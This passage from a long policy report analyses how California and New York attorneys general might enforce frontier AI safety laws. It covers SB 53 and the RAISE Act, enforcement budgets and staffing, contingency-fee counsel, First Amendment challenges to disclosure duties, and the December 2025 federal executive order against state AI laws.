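| Law on labeling AI-generated content | $1.2 million (requested) | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
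| Illegal online gambling | $1.1 million (enacted) | Unfair Competition Law Fund |
| Social media warning labels | $595,000 (requested) | Unfair Competition Law Fund |

The SB 53 request is about 0.16% of the department's budget. The department has almost 13 times the requested amount for disputes with the federal government, which it sued 73 times between January 2025 and the enactment of the budget. The Public Rights Division handles some of those disputes and also includes the consumer protection lawyers who were to enforce SB 53. Federal disputes could therefore compete with AI cases for senior lawyers' attention, even though the two are funded separately.

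SB 53's funding may also be less secure than the table suggests. The California Legislative Analyst's Office warned that the state's multiyear deficits left no room for new ongoing General Fund commitments. The legislature could cut the SB 53 team to save money without changing the law, and few voters would notice.

### Technical staff in California and New York

Lawyers who investigate a frontier developer need help from people who understand its systems. Cease, Weaver and colleagues (2025) reported in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that California Attorney General Rob Bonta planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". Such specialists can examine software and activity logs, then tell the lawyers which records to request. Cease and colleagues did not give salaries, start dates or the number of hires, so their report doesn't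 show what Bonta's office can now do.

SB 69, a 2025 bill, proposed that the department build its own expertise in AI, a bigger program that would have cost much more than the SB 53 team. The department estimated that this would take 28 staff and $7 million a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 69 (McNerney)* (2025). Those staff would also have worked on criminal law and the department's internal operations, so not all would have been available for cases against developers.

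On November 17, 2026, about six weeks before the RAISE Act takes effect, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit that will lead enforcement of the act, according to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026). The AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit, or ASSET, will also draft policy proposals, give technical help to other investigations, and work on privacy, cybersecurity, digital scams and online safety. Its leader, Cristy Phillips, was previously special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division.

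The unit is part of that division and will work closely with the existing Bureau of Internet and Technology. James's office was still building the team when the local news site FingerLakes1 published *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026). Neither news report gives the unit's budget or staff size.

A unit in charge of the RAISE Act makes it less likely that the law will go unused because nobody has the job of enforcing it. But the unit's other work could easily take up most of its time, because people who lose money to a scam complain to the AG, while a developer's failure to follow its safety framework may produce no complaint. A new law on children's chatbots will add to the workload in June 2027. The number of staff who work mainly on frontier developers would be a better sign of James's priorities than the unit's name.

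More is public about the separate office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The governor proposed $21.2 million and 32 new staff to study and regulate data brokers, frontier developers and other technology businesses, according to the New York Assembly Ways and Means Committee's *Yellow Book* (2026). The office got its first full-time employee only in September (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). New York could still end up with a well-funded office that receives incident reports and a much smaller unit under the attorney general that has to decide whether to sue over them.

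### Employees as a cheap source of evidence

In September 2026 James urged workers at AI companies to report unsafe or illegal practices through her office's whistleblower portal, where they can stay anonymous. According to FingerLakes1's *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), the alert named no company and invited information about any conduct in developing AI that might break state or federal law, including rules on data security and hacking. James could therefore act on some reports before the RAISE Act takes effect.

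A portal costs little to run, and a good report can save a lot of work. Suppose a company skipped a test it had promised in its framework. An AG who only suspects this has to demand all the company's records on testing, argue about the scope of the demand, and search whatever the company sends. An engineer who was there can name the test, the date and the message in which a manager canceled it. The AG can then subpoena that message, and the company would find it much harder to respond with public blog posts.

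A whistleblower's report is a lead, and the attorney general's office still has to obtain evidence it can use in court. Some reports will be mistaken or come from people with a grudge, and investigators may be unable to ask an anonymous source follow-up questions. The office also needs someone who can tell a serious safety failure from an ordinary engineering disagreement. Workers may stay silent if they fear losing their jobs, a bigger problem in New York because the RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own.

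### What a frontier case would cost

A case against a frontier developer would probably begin with months of argument over subpoenas. The state's lawyers would then have to review internal messages, test plans and the activity logs of AI agents. Software can sort this material quickly, but people still have to check anything they put before a judge. The state would need security experts to explain what went wrong and what a careful company would have done, and the company would hire its own experts to contradict them. The company could also ask the judge to dismiss the case, exclude evidence or rule without a trial, and appeal if it lost.

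California's gambling proposal gives one official estimate of the resources needed for cases against online businesses. The Department of Justice asked for two lawyers, a legal secretary and money for software consultants, financial consultants and expert witnesses. It expected to handle one or two cases at a time, each lasting about three years, according to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee. At $1.1 million a year, each case would cost between $1.7 million and $3.3 million. A frontier AI case would probably cost more because developers run their tests in private, whereas an illegal casino has to show its games to the public.

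Washington State's legal costs were about $3.5 million in its lawsuit against Meta over political advertising. The state requires companies that sell political ads to keep records about them and show these to anyone who asks. Its AG sued in 2020, and in 2022 a trial judge found 822 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $30,000 for each, or about $24.7 million. The judge also ordered Meta to pay triple the state's legal costs. Like many possible cases under SB 53, this was a dispute about disclosure, but it didn't require experts to reconstruct how an AI model had behaved.

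The department's antitrust plans suggest how much more staff and money difficult cases can require. In May it asked for 16 temporary positions and $4.1 million to handle complex antitrust cases, and 34 positions and $8.6 million for the next year (Eichelberger, 2026). By comparison, SB 53's eight positions look like enough for little more than one hard-fought case against a large developer. Bonta can move lawyers from other teams, but they would have to leave other work.

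### How contingency-fee counsel works

Contingency-fee counsel are private lawyers who sue for the state and take a share of what they recover. The arrangement lets an AG bring a case that the office's own budget can't cover.

An AG first has to choose a firm. Sometimes the office identifies a case and invites firms to compete for it, and sometimes a firm brings the idea to the AG. Selection rules vary by state. Florida requires its AG to explain in writing why a contingency fee is cost-effective and in the public interest, and to seek competing proposals unless that isn't feasible.

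The contract then sets the fee. Under Florida's scale, the lawyers' percentage falls as the recovery grows:

| Part of the recovery | Maximum share for the lawyers |
|---|---|
| First $10 million | 25% |
| $10 million to $15 million | 20% |
| $15 million to $20 million | 15% |
| $20 million to $25 million | 10% |
| Above $25 million | 5% |

On a recovery of $100 million, the maximum fee would be $8.5 million. Florida also caps the total fee at $50 million. Outside lawyers are helping Florida sue OpenAI, and this scale would limit their fee if they are working on contingency.

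The firm usually pays for experts, travel and document review as the case proceeds. It recovers these expenses from the award if the state wins and normally bears them if the state loses. The contract should specify whether the lawyers' percentage is calculated before or after expenses are deducted, because the difference can be millions of dollars.

The AG remains the client, and in principle the office's lawyers direct the strategy and decide whether to settle. In practice, their control depends on whether they understand the case well enough to overrule the outside firm, which may be difficult if the office hired it for expertise its own staff lack.

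### California's limits

California's courts have been wary of giving a government's lawyers a financial stake in winning. In *People ex rel. Clancy v. Superior Court* (1985), the city of Corona had hired a private lawyer, James Clancy, to sue an adult bookstore as a public nuisance. The city would pay him $60 an hour if it won and recovered its legal fees, and $30 otherwise. The California Supreme Court removed Clancy from the case. It reasoned that a government lawyer has to weigh the interests of the whole public, and that Clancy could not do this neutrally while being paid more for winning.

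The same court relaxed the rule in *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), after a group of counties and cities had hired private firms to sue makers of lead paint. The suit against the bookstore had threatened to close a business and raised free speech issues. The paint companies had long since stopped selling lead paint, so the suit did not threaten their current business. The court allowed contingency fees as long as government lawyers keep complete control of the case, supervise it personally and can veto the private lawyers' decisions. The government alone must also decide whether to settle, and the defendants must be free to contact its lawyers directly.

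A claim for SB 53 penalties alone would be closer to the lead paint case, because paying a penalty doesn't stop a company from operating. In 2018 a federal appeals court also rejected a constitutional challenge to a California district attorney's use of private lawyers to seek penalties under the UCL. But Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change how it tests its models, and the October plaintiffs want limits that could halt some testing. A company could argue that such demands threaten its current business, as in the bookstore case, and ask the judge to remove any contingency-fee lawyers. Even if the judge refused, the request could delay the case by months.

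California's civil service rules are another obstacle because they generally bar state agencies from hiring outsiders for work their own employees could do. The AG would have to show that an exception applied, such as a need for specialist skills the office lacked.

### The fee rules behind Texas's case against Meta

Texas hired private firms for the biometric case that Meta settled for $1.4 billion. Texas law required their contract to set the fee at the smaller of two amounts. The first is the hours the lawyers worked times an hourly rate of up to $1,000, times a multiplier of up to four that rewards them for taking a risk. The second is a percentage of the recovery, up to 35%. A higher multiplier or percentage requires the legislature's approval.

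For a $1.4 billion settlement, 35% is $490 million. To earn that much at the highest possible rate, $4,000 an hour, the firms would have had to work 122,500 hours, about what 60 full-time lawyers work in a year. The limit based on hours therefore probably kept the fee well below 35%. Texas adopted these rules in 1999, after arbitrators awarded $3.3 billion to the private lawyers in the state's tobacco case.

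### How many violations would attract a firm

A simplified calculation shows how many SB 53 violations a private firm would need. Assume that a case costs the firm $5 million, that the chance of winning is 50%, that the firm receives 20% of the recovery, and that the court imposes the full $1 million for each violation. The firm breaks even on average when:

violations = cost ÷ (chance of winning × fee share × penalty per violation)

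= $5 million ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 × $1 million) = 50

With 50 violations, a win would bring in $50 million and earn the firm a $10 million fee. Since the firm would win only half the time, its average fee would be $5 million, which equals its costs. It would need more violations to make a profit, or to break even if it expected the judge to impose less than the maximum. Under Florida's sliding scale, the fee would reach $10 million only if the recovery reached $130 million, so the firm would need 130 violations to break even.

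A case over one missing report would earn the firm an average of $100,000 under the original assumptions. Such a case should cost much less than $5 million, because anyone can check whether a report exists. But even if victory were certain, the fee would be only $200,000, which would cover little of the cost of suing a company willing to dispute every point. The 80 incidents that OpenAI admitted would attract a firm only if the state could prove that most of them violated SB 53.

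Washington's case against Meta would also have been a bad investment for private lawyers. A 20% share of the penalty would have been about $4.9 million. With a 50% chance of winning, their expected fee would have been $2.5 million, less than the $3.5 million in costs. The state brought the case anyway. An AG's office with salaried lawyers doesn't have to make a profit, so public funding matters most for cases that would protect people but bring in little money.

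### Arguments about private lawyers

Business groups such as the US Chamber of Commerce have long objected that law firms give money to AGs' campaigns and then receive valuable contracts. Even without a corrupt bargain, a firm that brings an AG a finished proposal can influence which companies the state sues. The AG may then choose the most profitable case over the one that would prevent the most harm.

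The objection about money is especially strong for frontier safety, because a lawyer who receives a share of the recovery earns nothing from a promise to improve testing. If OpenAI offered a choice between $200 million with weak safety terms and $20 million with outside inspections, a contingency-fee firm would earn far more from the first offer and so have a clear reason to prefer it. The AG has the final decision, but would probably hear about both offers from that firm.

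Supporters reply that many cases would never be brought without these firms. A private firm can match a large company's spending, and taxpayers lose little if the case fails. Texas had brought no public case under its biometric law for two decades before it sued Meta with the help of private lawyers. Technology companies also give money to AGs' associations, so keeping private firms out would not remove donors' influence.

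Both sides have a point, and some of the problems can be solved. Competitive bidding and published contracts make favoritism easier to detect. An AG could also pay a firm by the hour for work on safety terms, or have salaried lawyers negotiate those terms separately. Neither approach would make a small SB 53 case profitable, so the office would still have to pay for it.

### Where the penalties go

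SB 53 doesn't assign its penalties to a particular fund, so by default they go into California's General Fund. The AG can't spend them unless the legislature appropriates the money. The RAISE Act's penalties also appear to go to New York's general fund by default. The fees that New York charges large developers support the office in the Department of Financial Services, not the AG's new unit.

UCL penalties are more useful to California's AG than SB 53 penalties. The state's share of a UCL penalty goes into the Unfair Competition Law Fund, which pays for the AG's consumer protection investigations and lawsuits. The gambling team expects money from successful cases to help fund its work in the long term, but the SB 53 team can't expect the same from SB 53 penalties. This gives Bonta a financial reason to use the UCL against OpenAI, although there is no public evidence that it influenced him.

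The fund is also nearly empty. The state borrowed $130 million from it for the General Fund in 2024-25 and $150 million in 2025-26, and the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee expected its balance to fall from $216 million to $1.9 million in two years. The state plans to repay the loans around 2027-28 but has no binding deadline. Until then, a large UCL penalty would be especially valuable to the AG's office, but the loans show that the state can use the fund's money for other purposes.

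## Court rulings on free speech and required AI disclosures

If an AG sues under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, a court could strike down part of the law as well as reject the case. Both acts work mainly by requiring companies to produce safety frameworks, transparency reports and incident reports. The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as forbid it, and it protects companies too. A developer facing a penalty could therefore argue that the state had no right to demand the document. The UCL and public nuisance law, which California Attorney General Rob Bonta used against OpenAI, don't require anyone to publish a report, so they are much less open to this challenge.

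### Three tests for compelled disclosure

Compelled disclosure is a legal duty to publish or report information. Judges apply one of three tests to it, and the choice of test often decides the case. Strict scrutiny is the default when the government tells someone what to say. The state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely succeeds. Commercial speech, at its core speech that proposes a sale, gets less protection. Under the intermediate test from *Central Hudson* (1980), the state needs a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance that interest without going further than necessary.

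The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs, and the US Supreme Court let Ohio require the missing information. Under *Zauderer*, a state can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells, as long as the requirement is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. According to *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026), most disclosure laws survive once a court decides that this test applies.

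In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the lenient *Zauderer* test harder to use. California had required licensed pregnancy centers, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about the state's free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice was not about the centers' own services and abortion was a controversial topic. But the Court added that it was not questioning long-accepted health and safety warnings, or factual and uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products, so both sides in an AI case could cite the opinion.

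The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since treated scientific disagreement as a kind of controversy. It let Berkeley require a notice in phone shops about radiation guidelines, but it blocked a cancer warning for the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about catastrophic risk from AI, so a developer could make the same argument. The best reply is that a developer writes its own framework and can include its doubts, whereas California supplied the glyphosate warning. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, makes a similar point in a brief defending California's law on AI training data.

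### The closest cases

| Required disclosure | Main ruling | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that online services pose to children (California) | Ninth Circuit, August 2024 | Reports blocked |
| Social media policies on hate speech and similar subjects (California) | Ninth Circuit, September 2024 | Reports blocked, then a settlement |
| Reasons for drug price increases (Oregon) | Ninth Circuit, 2025 | Free speech challenge failed |
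| Summaries of AI training data (California) | Federal trial court, March 2026 | Law still in force, appeal pending |
| Social media policies on hate speech and similar subjects (New York) | Federal trial court, August 2026 | Challenge dismissed |

The most expensive defeat for Bonta's office concerned AB 587, a 2022 law that required large social media companies to report to the AG twice a year. The reports had to explain whether and how a company's terms of service defined hate speech, extremism, disinformation, harassment and foreign political interference, and how often the company acted against such posts. A company that omitted or misrepresented required information could owe up to $15,000 per violation per day. X Corp., the owner of the platform X, sued in September 2023. A trial judge upheld the reporting requirement under *Zauderer*, but the Ninth Circuit reversed.

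In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Milan Smith (2024) accepted that a platform's existing terms and policies may be commercial speech. He thought the reports California required went further, because they made companies restate their practices in the state's language and reveal their opinions on politically sensitive subjects. He rejected the idea that a disclosure is commercial whenever it might help customers choose, writing that this theory would let a state make a company reveal its managers' political affiliations. Smith applied strict scrutiny, and California did not argue that the reports could survive it.

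In the settlement that followed, California conceded that the disputed provisions violated the First Amendment and agreed to pay X $345,576 for the cost of its challenge, according to *California AG Abandons Key Parts of California's Mandatory Editorial Transparency Law* on Eric Goldman's blog. X dropped its challenge to the rest of the law. Platforms still have to post their terms of service, but the AG has permanently lost the power to enforce the provisions that required the most revealing disclosures.

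*NetChoice v. Bonta* may be an even worse precedent for the AI laws, because it involved risk assessments. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required online businesses to report on the risks their products posed to children and on their plans to reduce them. The industry group NetChoice challenged the act before it took effect. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and blocked the reporting requirement because it made businesses "opine on and mitigate" the risk of children seeing harmful content, as Sokhansanj and Arnold recount. The court also found that the state could have tried less restrictive methods, such as educating parents or encouraging voluntary filters.

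The later history of that case is more encouraging for an AG. By the time the case returned to the Ninth Circuit, a trial judge had blocked the entire act, according to Bloomberg Law's *NetChoice's Internet Law Win Hits Roadblock* (2026). On March 12, 2026, the same three judges who had ruled for X lifted much of that order (Smith, 2026, *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*). Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) explains that NetChoice had not met the demanding standard for a facial challenge, which attacks a law in general instead of its effect on one company. But the judges kept the block on provisions limiting data use and manipulative design, because those provisions were probably too vague.

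### Training data and New York's hate-speech reports

The first major test of an AI disclosure law began on December 29, 2025, when Elon Musk's company xAI challenged California's AB 2013 in court, three days before the law took effect. AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of the data used to train their models, covering 12 topics such as the data's sources and whether it includes personal information. xAI argued that the law compelled speech, was vague, and destroyed trade secrets that were valuable because they weren't public.

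Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training disclosure law on March 4, 2026. According to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), he found that the summaries the law requires were probably commercial speech because they helped people compare models. Bernal was inclined to consider them factual and uncontroversial, but he applied the stricter *Central Hudson* test because the Supreme Court has rarely used the *Zauderer* test outside cases of misleading advertising. He thought xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning but was not likely to. Further evidence might show that the summaries were of little use to consumers or that California had demanded more than it needed.

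xAI appealed. Popular AI (2026) reported in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that the company asked the Ninth Circuit on November 18 to reverse Bernal, and that the court had published no decision by November 28. A narrow decision about trade secrets would matter little to SB 53, which lets developers redact them. A holding that AI disclosures aren't commercial speech could threaten SB 53 directly, and it would give companies a precedent to cite against the RAISE Act in New York. Supporters of AI regulation recognize the danger but think xAI will probably lose, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*.

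Bernal's reasoning somewhat conflicts with Smith's warning that usefulness to customers isn't enough. A 2025 case about drug prices helps California more. Oregon makes drug companies report the reasons for certain price increases to a state agency, which posts most of the information online. The Ninth Circuit held that these reports were commercial speech and that the requirement survived intermediate scrutiny, according to the court's summary in the appendix to a Supreme Court petition by PhRMA (2026), the drug industry's trade association. Because companies must explain their pricing decisions, the ruling suggests that a state can sometimes require explanations as well as plain facts such as ingredients.

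PhRMA's petition puts that precedent in some doubt. In June 2026 the Supreme Court asked the Trump administration for its views on whether to hear the case. The Court eventually takes roughly 70% to 75% of such cases, according to Morgan (2026), in *Justices’ “CVSG” Signals Interest in Drug Companies’ Challenge to Oregon Compelled Speech*. Morgan, a lawyer at a pro-business legal foundation, objects that a company can never be sure it has explained enough to avoid a penalty. xAI (2026), though outside the drug industry, also urged the justices to take the case. A win for PhRMA could weaken disclosure requirements in every industry, including AI.

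New York has fared better in court. Its Stop Hiding Hate Act requires social media companies to disclose how they deal with hate speech, extremism and disinformation, much as AB 587 did. X sued over this law too, but Judge John Cronan dismissed the case on August 26, 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk’s X Suit Against New York Law on Hate-Speech, Disinformation* (2026). He held that the First Amendment "poses no obstacle" to the law because it only requires companies to speak truthfully about what they offer.

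Courts therefore ruled in opposite ways on very similar laws in California and New York. Ninth Circuit decisions don't bind judges in New York, and no other judge has to follow Cronan's decision. But if his reasoning survives, New York Attorney General Letitia James can enforce a disclosure law with less constitutional risk than Bonta can, which could make her office the better one to bring the first frontier safety case.

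### Which duties look most exposed

The duties to publish a frontier AI framework and summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments look most exposed to a free speech challenge. They require a developer to judge how dangerous its models are and whether its safeguards are good enough, using the state's definition of catastrophic risk. A company would compare this to the children's risk reports that the Ninth Circuit blocked. It would also argue that parts of a framework have little to do with a sale, because they cover models used only inside the company.

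The state's best answer is that a framework describes existing safety practices, and Smith accepted that a company's existing policies may be commercial speech. Those practices concern physical danger from a product, not which opinions people may post online. The state's interest would also be unusually strong. Bernal doubted whether curiosity about training data could justify a law, but a judge would have trouble treating the prevention of mass deaths as insubstantial. SB 53 therefore serves a stronger state interest than AB 2013, though its connection to commerce is weaker.

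The argument is closest when a developer must defend a judgment, such as why a risk is acceptable. A description of a test the company runs is much easier to present as fact. New York's requirement to describe each subject "in detail" makes it easier for a company to argue, under *Central Hudson*, that the state demanded more than it needed.

Other parts of the public transparency reports are safer from free speech challenges. A model's intended uses and the restrictions on it are ordinary product information, like the contents of a label.

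The duty to follow a framework regulates what a company does, so a free speech challenge to it would be weak. The company chose its commitments and can change them, provided it publishes and explains the change. A better argument would be that a commitment is too vague to enforce, since nobody should be penalized for breaking a rule that an ordinary reader can't understand. That argument is awkward for a company that wrote the unclear sentence itself, as OpenAI did in the framework that the Midas Project accused it of breaking. However, if a court struck down the requirement to publish a framework, companies could stop writing them, and an AG would have no commitments to enforce.

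Among the required disclosures, incident reports probably fall in the middle in their exposure to free speech challenges. They go confidentially to a state agency and are mostly factual, covering what happened, when, and why it qualifies. The Oregon ruling supports such reports. But the children's risk reports were also confidential, and the Ninth Circuit held in 2024 that confidentiality did not make the First Amendment irrelevant. A company could also call the item on deceptive models vague, because the company must decide whether a model's behavior showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. The confidential summaries about internal models are more exposed because they consist largely of such judgments.

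The rule against false statements looks safest because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial speech and the rule doesn't force a company to say anything. The company's best argument is that the rule isn't limited to advertising. A penalty for a chief executive's essay arguing that fears about AI were exaggerated, for example, would look like punishment for taking part in a public debate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so the First Amendment can protect false statements outside commerce. The exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces this problem, and an AG could avoid most of it by choosing a specific claim made to customers, such as that the company had run a test that never took place.

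### What an attorney general risks by suing first

The first enforcement action would give a company a reason to challenge SB 53 in court. A developer that can comply by publishing a document may not want to spend years in litigation and look hostile to safety. Once the AG demands $10 million and accuses it of dishonesty, a constitutional challenge adds little to the expense and bad publicity it already faces. The suit would also supply the detailed facts that xAI lacked. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), Bernal criticized xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry.

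A loss on appeal would still have effects after the AG who brought the case left office. Other companies could rely on the precedent, and if a court ordered the AG's office not to enforce a provision, the order would bind the next AG too. Only a higher court or a rewritten statute could reverse these effects. Even a law that nobody has enforced can lead companies to publish frameworks, and the office might lose that benefit as well.

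Courts are less likely to strike down an entire disclosure law than particular provisions. Much of AB 587 survived X's lawsuit. In the 2026 children's design case, the Ninth Circuit lifted the order blocking the valid remainder of the act because it could not yet tell whether that part could stand alone, according to MLex's *Most of California’s age-appropriate design law can go forward* (2026). If a judge struck down SB 53's requirement for risk-assessment summaries, the law's ban on false statements could easily remain in force.

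Legal fees add a smaller cost. Federal civil rights law generally lets someone who wins a constitutional claim against state officials recover reasonable fees, while a state that wins normally recovers its own only if the claim was frivolous. The $345,576 that California agreed to pay X is about a third of the maximum penalty for one SB 53 violation, and about 16% of the $2.2 million the governor requested for a year of SB 53 enforcement. A case that reached the Supreme Court could cost far more. The Supreme Court limited this risk in *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), holding that a plaintiff who wins only a temporary order before the case becomes moot can't collect fees under the civil rights law.

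An AG can reduce the danger by choosing the first case carefully. A suit over a clear lie about safety testing would endanger much less of the statute than one over an inadequate explanation of risk. It also helps the AG to sue in state court before the company sues in federal court. Federal judges generally refuse to interfere with a state's pending civil enforcement case, under a doctrine that began with *Younger v. Harris* (1971). The company would then have to raise its First Amendment defense before a state judge, and winning wouldn't by itself entitle it to attorney's fees under the federal civil rights law.

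### Companies can sue without waiting

The strongest objection to holding back on enforcement is that companies can sue to block a law before the state has used it against them, which is called a pre-enforcement challenge. X, NetChoice and xAI all did this. Sokhansanj (2026) notes in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that California had not yet enforced AB 2013 when xAI sued. An AG who never enforces SB 53 can still have to defend it, with less control over the facts and timing than in a case the AG brings.

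Suppose that p is the probability that a court would strike down a provision if a company challenged it, and q is the probability that some company would challenge it even if the AG never sued. If an enforcement action makes a challenge certain, the added risk of losing the provision is:

added risk = p × (1 − q)

If p is 20% and q is 50%, a suit by the AG adds 10 percentage points of risk. If q is 90%, it adds only 2. These numbers are invented, and p would depend on the case the AG chose, but they illustrate why fear of losing the statute is a weaker reason to wait when companies are already inclined to sue.

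Waiting to enforce a law can still offer some protection against a court challenge. To bring a pre-enforcement challenge in federal court, a company has to show a credible threat of enforcement, which would be harder after years without a case. A new law is easier to challenge because judges usually assume that the state intends to enforce it. This will apply to the RAISE Act when it takes effect in January. The US Justice Department could also make a private challenge more attractive to companies by supporting it.

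In mid-2026, the clearest threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act was xAI's appeal, which Transformer said in July could endanger both acts as a side effect. In June, Sokhansanj and Arnold had discussed court challenges to laws like SB 53 as a future possibility. Neither source mentioned a lawsuit against either act, though one may have been filed.

A company that has publicly supported a law is less likely to challenge it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that California should strengthen it. Either company would look inconsistent if it then called the law unconstitutional, and a judge might doubt that a duty the company had praised was unduly burdensome. But endorsing a law doesn't waive the right to challenge it, and a company facing a large penalty might accept the embarrassment. A company could also support the duty to publish a framework while objecting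 to how an AG interpreted one sentence.

Support from two developers also doesn't prevent a third from suing. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page from an AI policy group, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with AB 2013 while xAI fought it. A trade association could also sue on behalf of members that don't want to be named in the case.

xAI's own conduct suggests that companies distinguish between kinds of disclosure. Among the documents cited by Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology is a frontier AI framework that xAI dated December 30, 2025, one day after it sued over training data and two days before SB 53 took effect. Publishing a safety framework may have cost xAI little, whereas it considered its datasets valuable secrets. That could change if an AG tried to penalize the company for breaking a promise in the framework.

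## Federal lawsuits, funding conditions and the December 2025 executive order

The federal government, like companies, can challenge SB 53 and the RAISE Act. On December 11, 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws in court and withhold money from states that have them. As of early December 2026, there is no known federal lawsuit against either act and no known Commerce Department list that names them.

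The lack of a lawsuit is fairly reliable evidence, because the US Justice Department publicizes its suits against states. For example, acting US attorney general Todd Blanche publicly defended its July 2026 suits against California and Virginia over their gun laws, according to CBS News' *Justice Department sues Virginia, California over gun laws* (2026).

Sources conflict on whether the Commerce Department has published its list of state AI laws. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* reports that the list was published on March 11, 2026 and includes SB 53. Six weeks after that date, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that Commerce had not published anything. Axios is the more reliable source, and there is no later report of a published list.

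### What the order directs agencies to do

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI. It gave the US attorney general 30 days to create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state laws that conflict with that policy. The task force can argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful. Pam Bondi, then the US attorney general, announced the task force on January 9, 2026, according to The Machine Herald (2026).

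The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish an evaluation of state AI laws, identifying "onerous" ones and referring some to the task force. At a minimum, it must identify laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in violation of the Constitution. SB 53 and the RAISE Act are obvious candidates for the second category because both work mainly through disclosure, though neither dictates what a model produces.

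The order also requires Commerce, as far as federal law allows, to exclude states with listed laws from part of the remaining funds in the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion program that pays for internet connections. Other agencies must consider whether their discretionary grants could carry similar conditions. A state that already has an objectionable AI law might keep such a grant by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while the grant lasts.

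Those agreements are the part of the order aimed most directly at attorneys general. They could also cause a dispute within a state, because the agency that receives a grant usually answers to the governor, while California's AG alone can seek SB 53's penalties. It isn't clear that a governor could agree to limit an independently elected official's enforcement discretion.

The executive order also gives tasks to two independent regulators. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must consider whether to adopt a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on deceptive business practices, must explain when that ban overrides state laws that require changes to AI models' truthful outputs.

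The order also requires White House advisers to draft a federal statute preempting state AI laws that conflict with its policy. Their draft may not preempt lawful state rules on child safety, most rules on data centers, or rules on a state government's own use of AI. If Congress passed such a statute, an AG could keep enforcing protections for children who use chatbots but might no longer be able to enforce SB 53. That difference would give AGs another reason to prefer child-safety cases.

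| Instrument | Deadline | Known result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Litigation task force | January 10, 2026 | Created in January; the department has joined one company's suit against a state and supported another |
| Commerce list of state laws | March 11, 2026 | None published |
| Broadband conditions on AI laws | March 11, 2026 | None issued |
| Conditions on other grants | None | None tied to SB 53 or the RAISE Act |
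| FCC proceeding on disclosure | 90 days after Commerce's list | Deadline not yet running |
| FTC policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1, no final version |
| Draft federal statute | None | Four-page framework in March, no statute |

Commerce's delay in publishing the list has also held up the broadband exclusion, which applies only to states with listed laws, and the FCC's 90-day period, which starts when Commerce publishes. The Justice Department doesn't have to wait, because the order lets the task force challenge laws that aren't on the list.

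### The Colorado and Minnesota cases

Both of the Justice Department's known interventions supported xAI. The first was in a lawsuit xAI filed on April 9, 2026 over a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide matters such as whom to hire or lend to. The department moved to join the suit as a party on April 24. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the law violated the Equal Protection Clause by making companies prevent unintentional differences between groups, and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity. PPC Land's *U.S. joins xAI's fight against Colorado's AI bias law* (2026) called the move the first time the federal government had directly joined litigation against a state AI law.

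Colorado replaced the law in May with a narrower one that takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies will have to tell people when AI is used to make important decisions about them, and people will be able to request a human review. The court fight over what remains of the old law was continuing in late October, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*.

In July the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement arguing that a state law is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. Its main example was Colorado's law, and it accused the state of coercing companies into altering their models' outputs for ideological reasons. Stateline pointed out that Colorado had already repealed that provision. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) instead describes the proposal as an attack on the revised law. The FTC's description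 fits the old ban on discrimination better than the new duty to notify people.

Digital rights groups urged the FTC to withdraw the proposal. EFF (2026) argued that the agency can't preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced. EPIC (2026) added that the FTC had not shown how a company would deceive anyone by complying with a state law. Both groups favor consumer regulation, but they have a strong legal point because a policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply a statute and doesn't have the force of a regulation.

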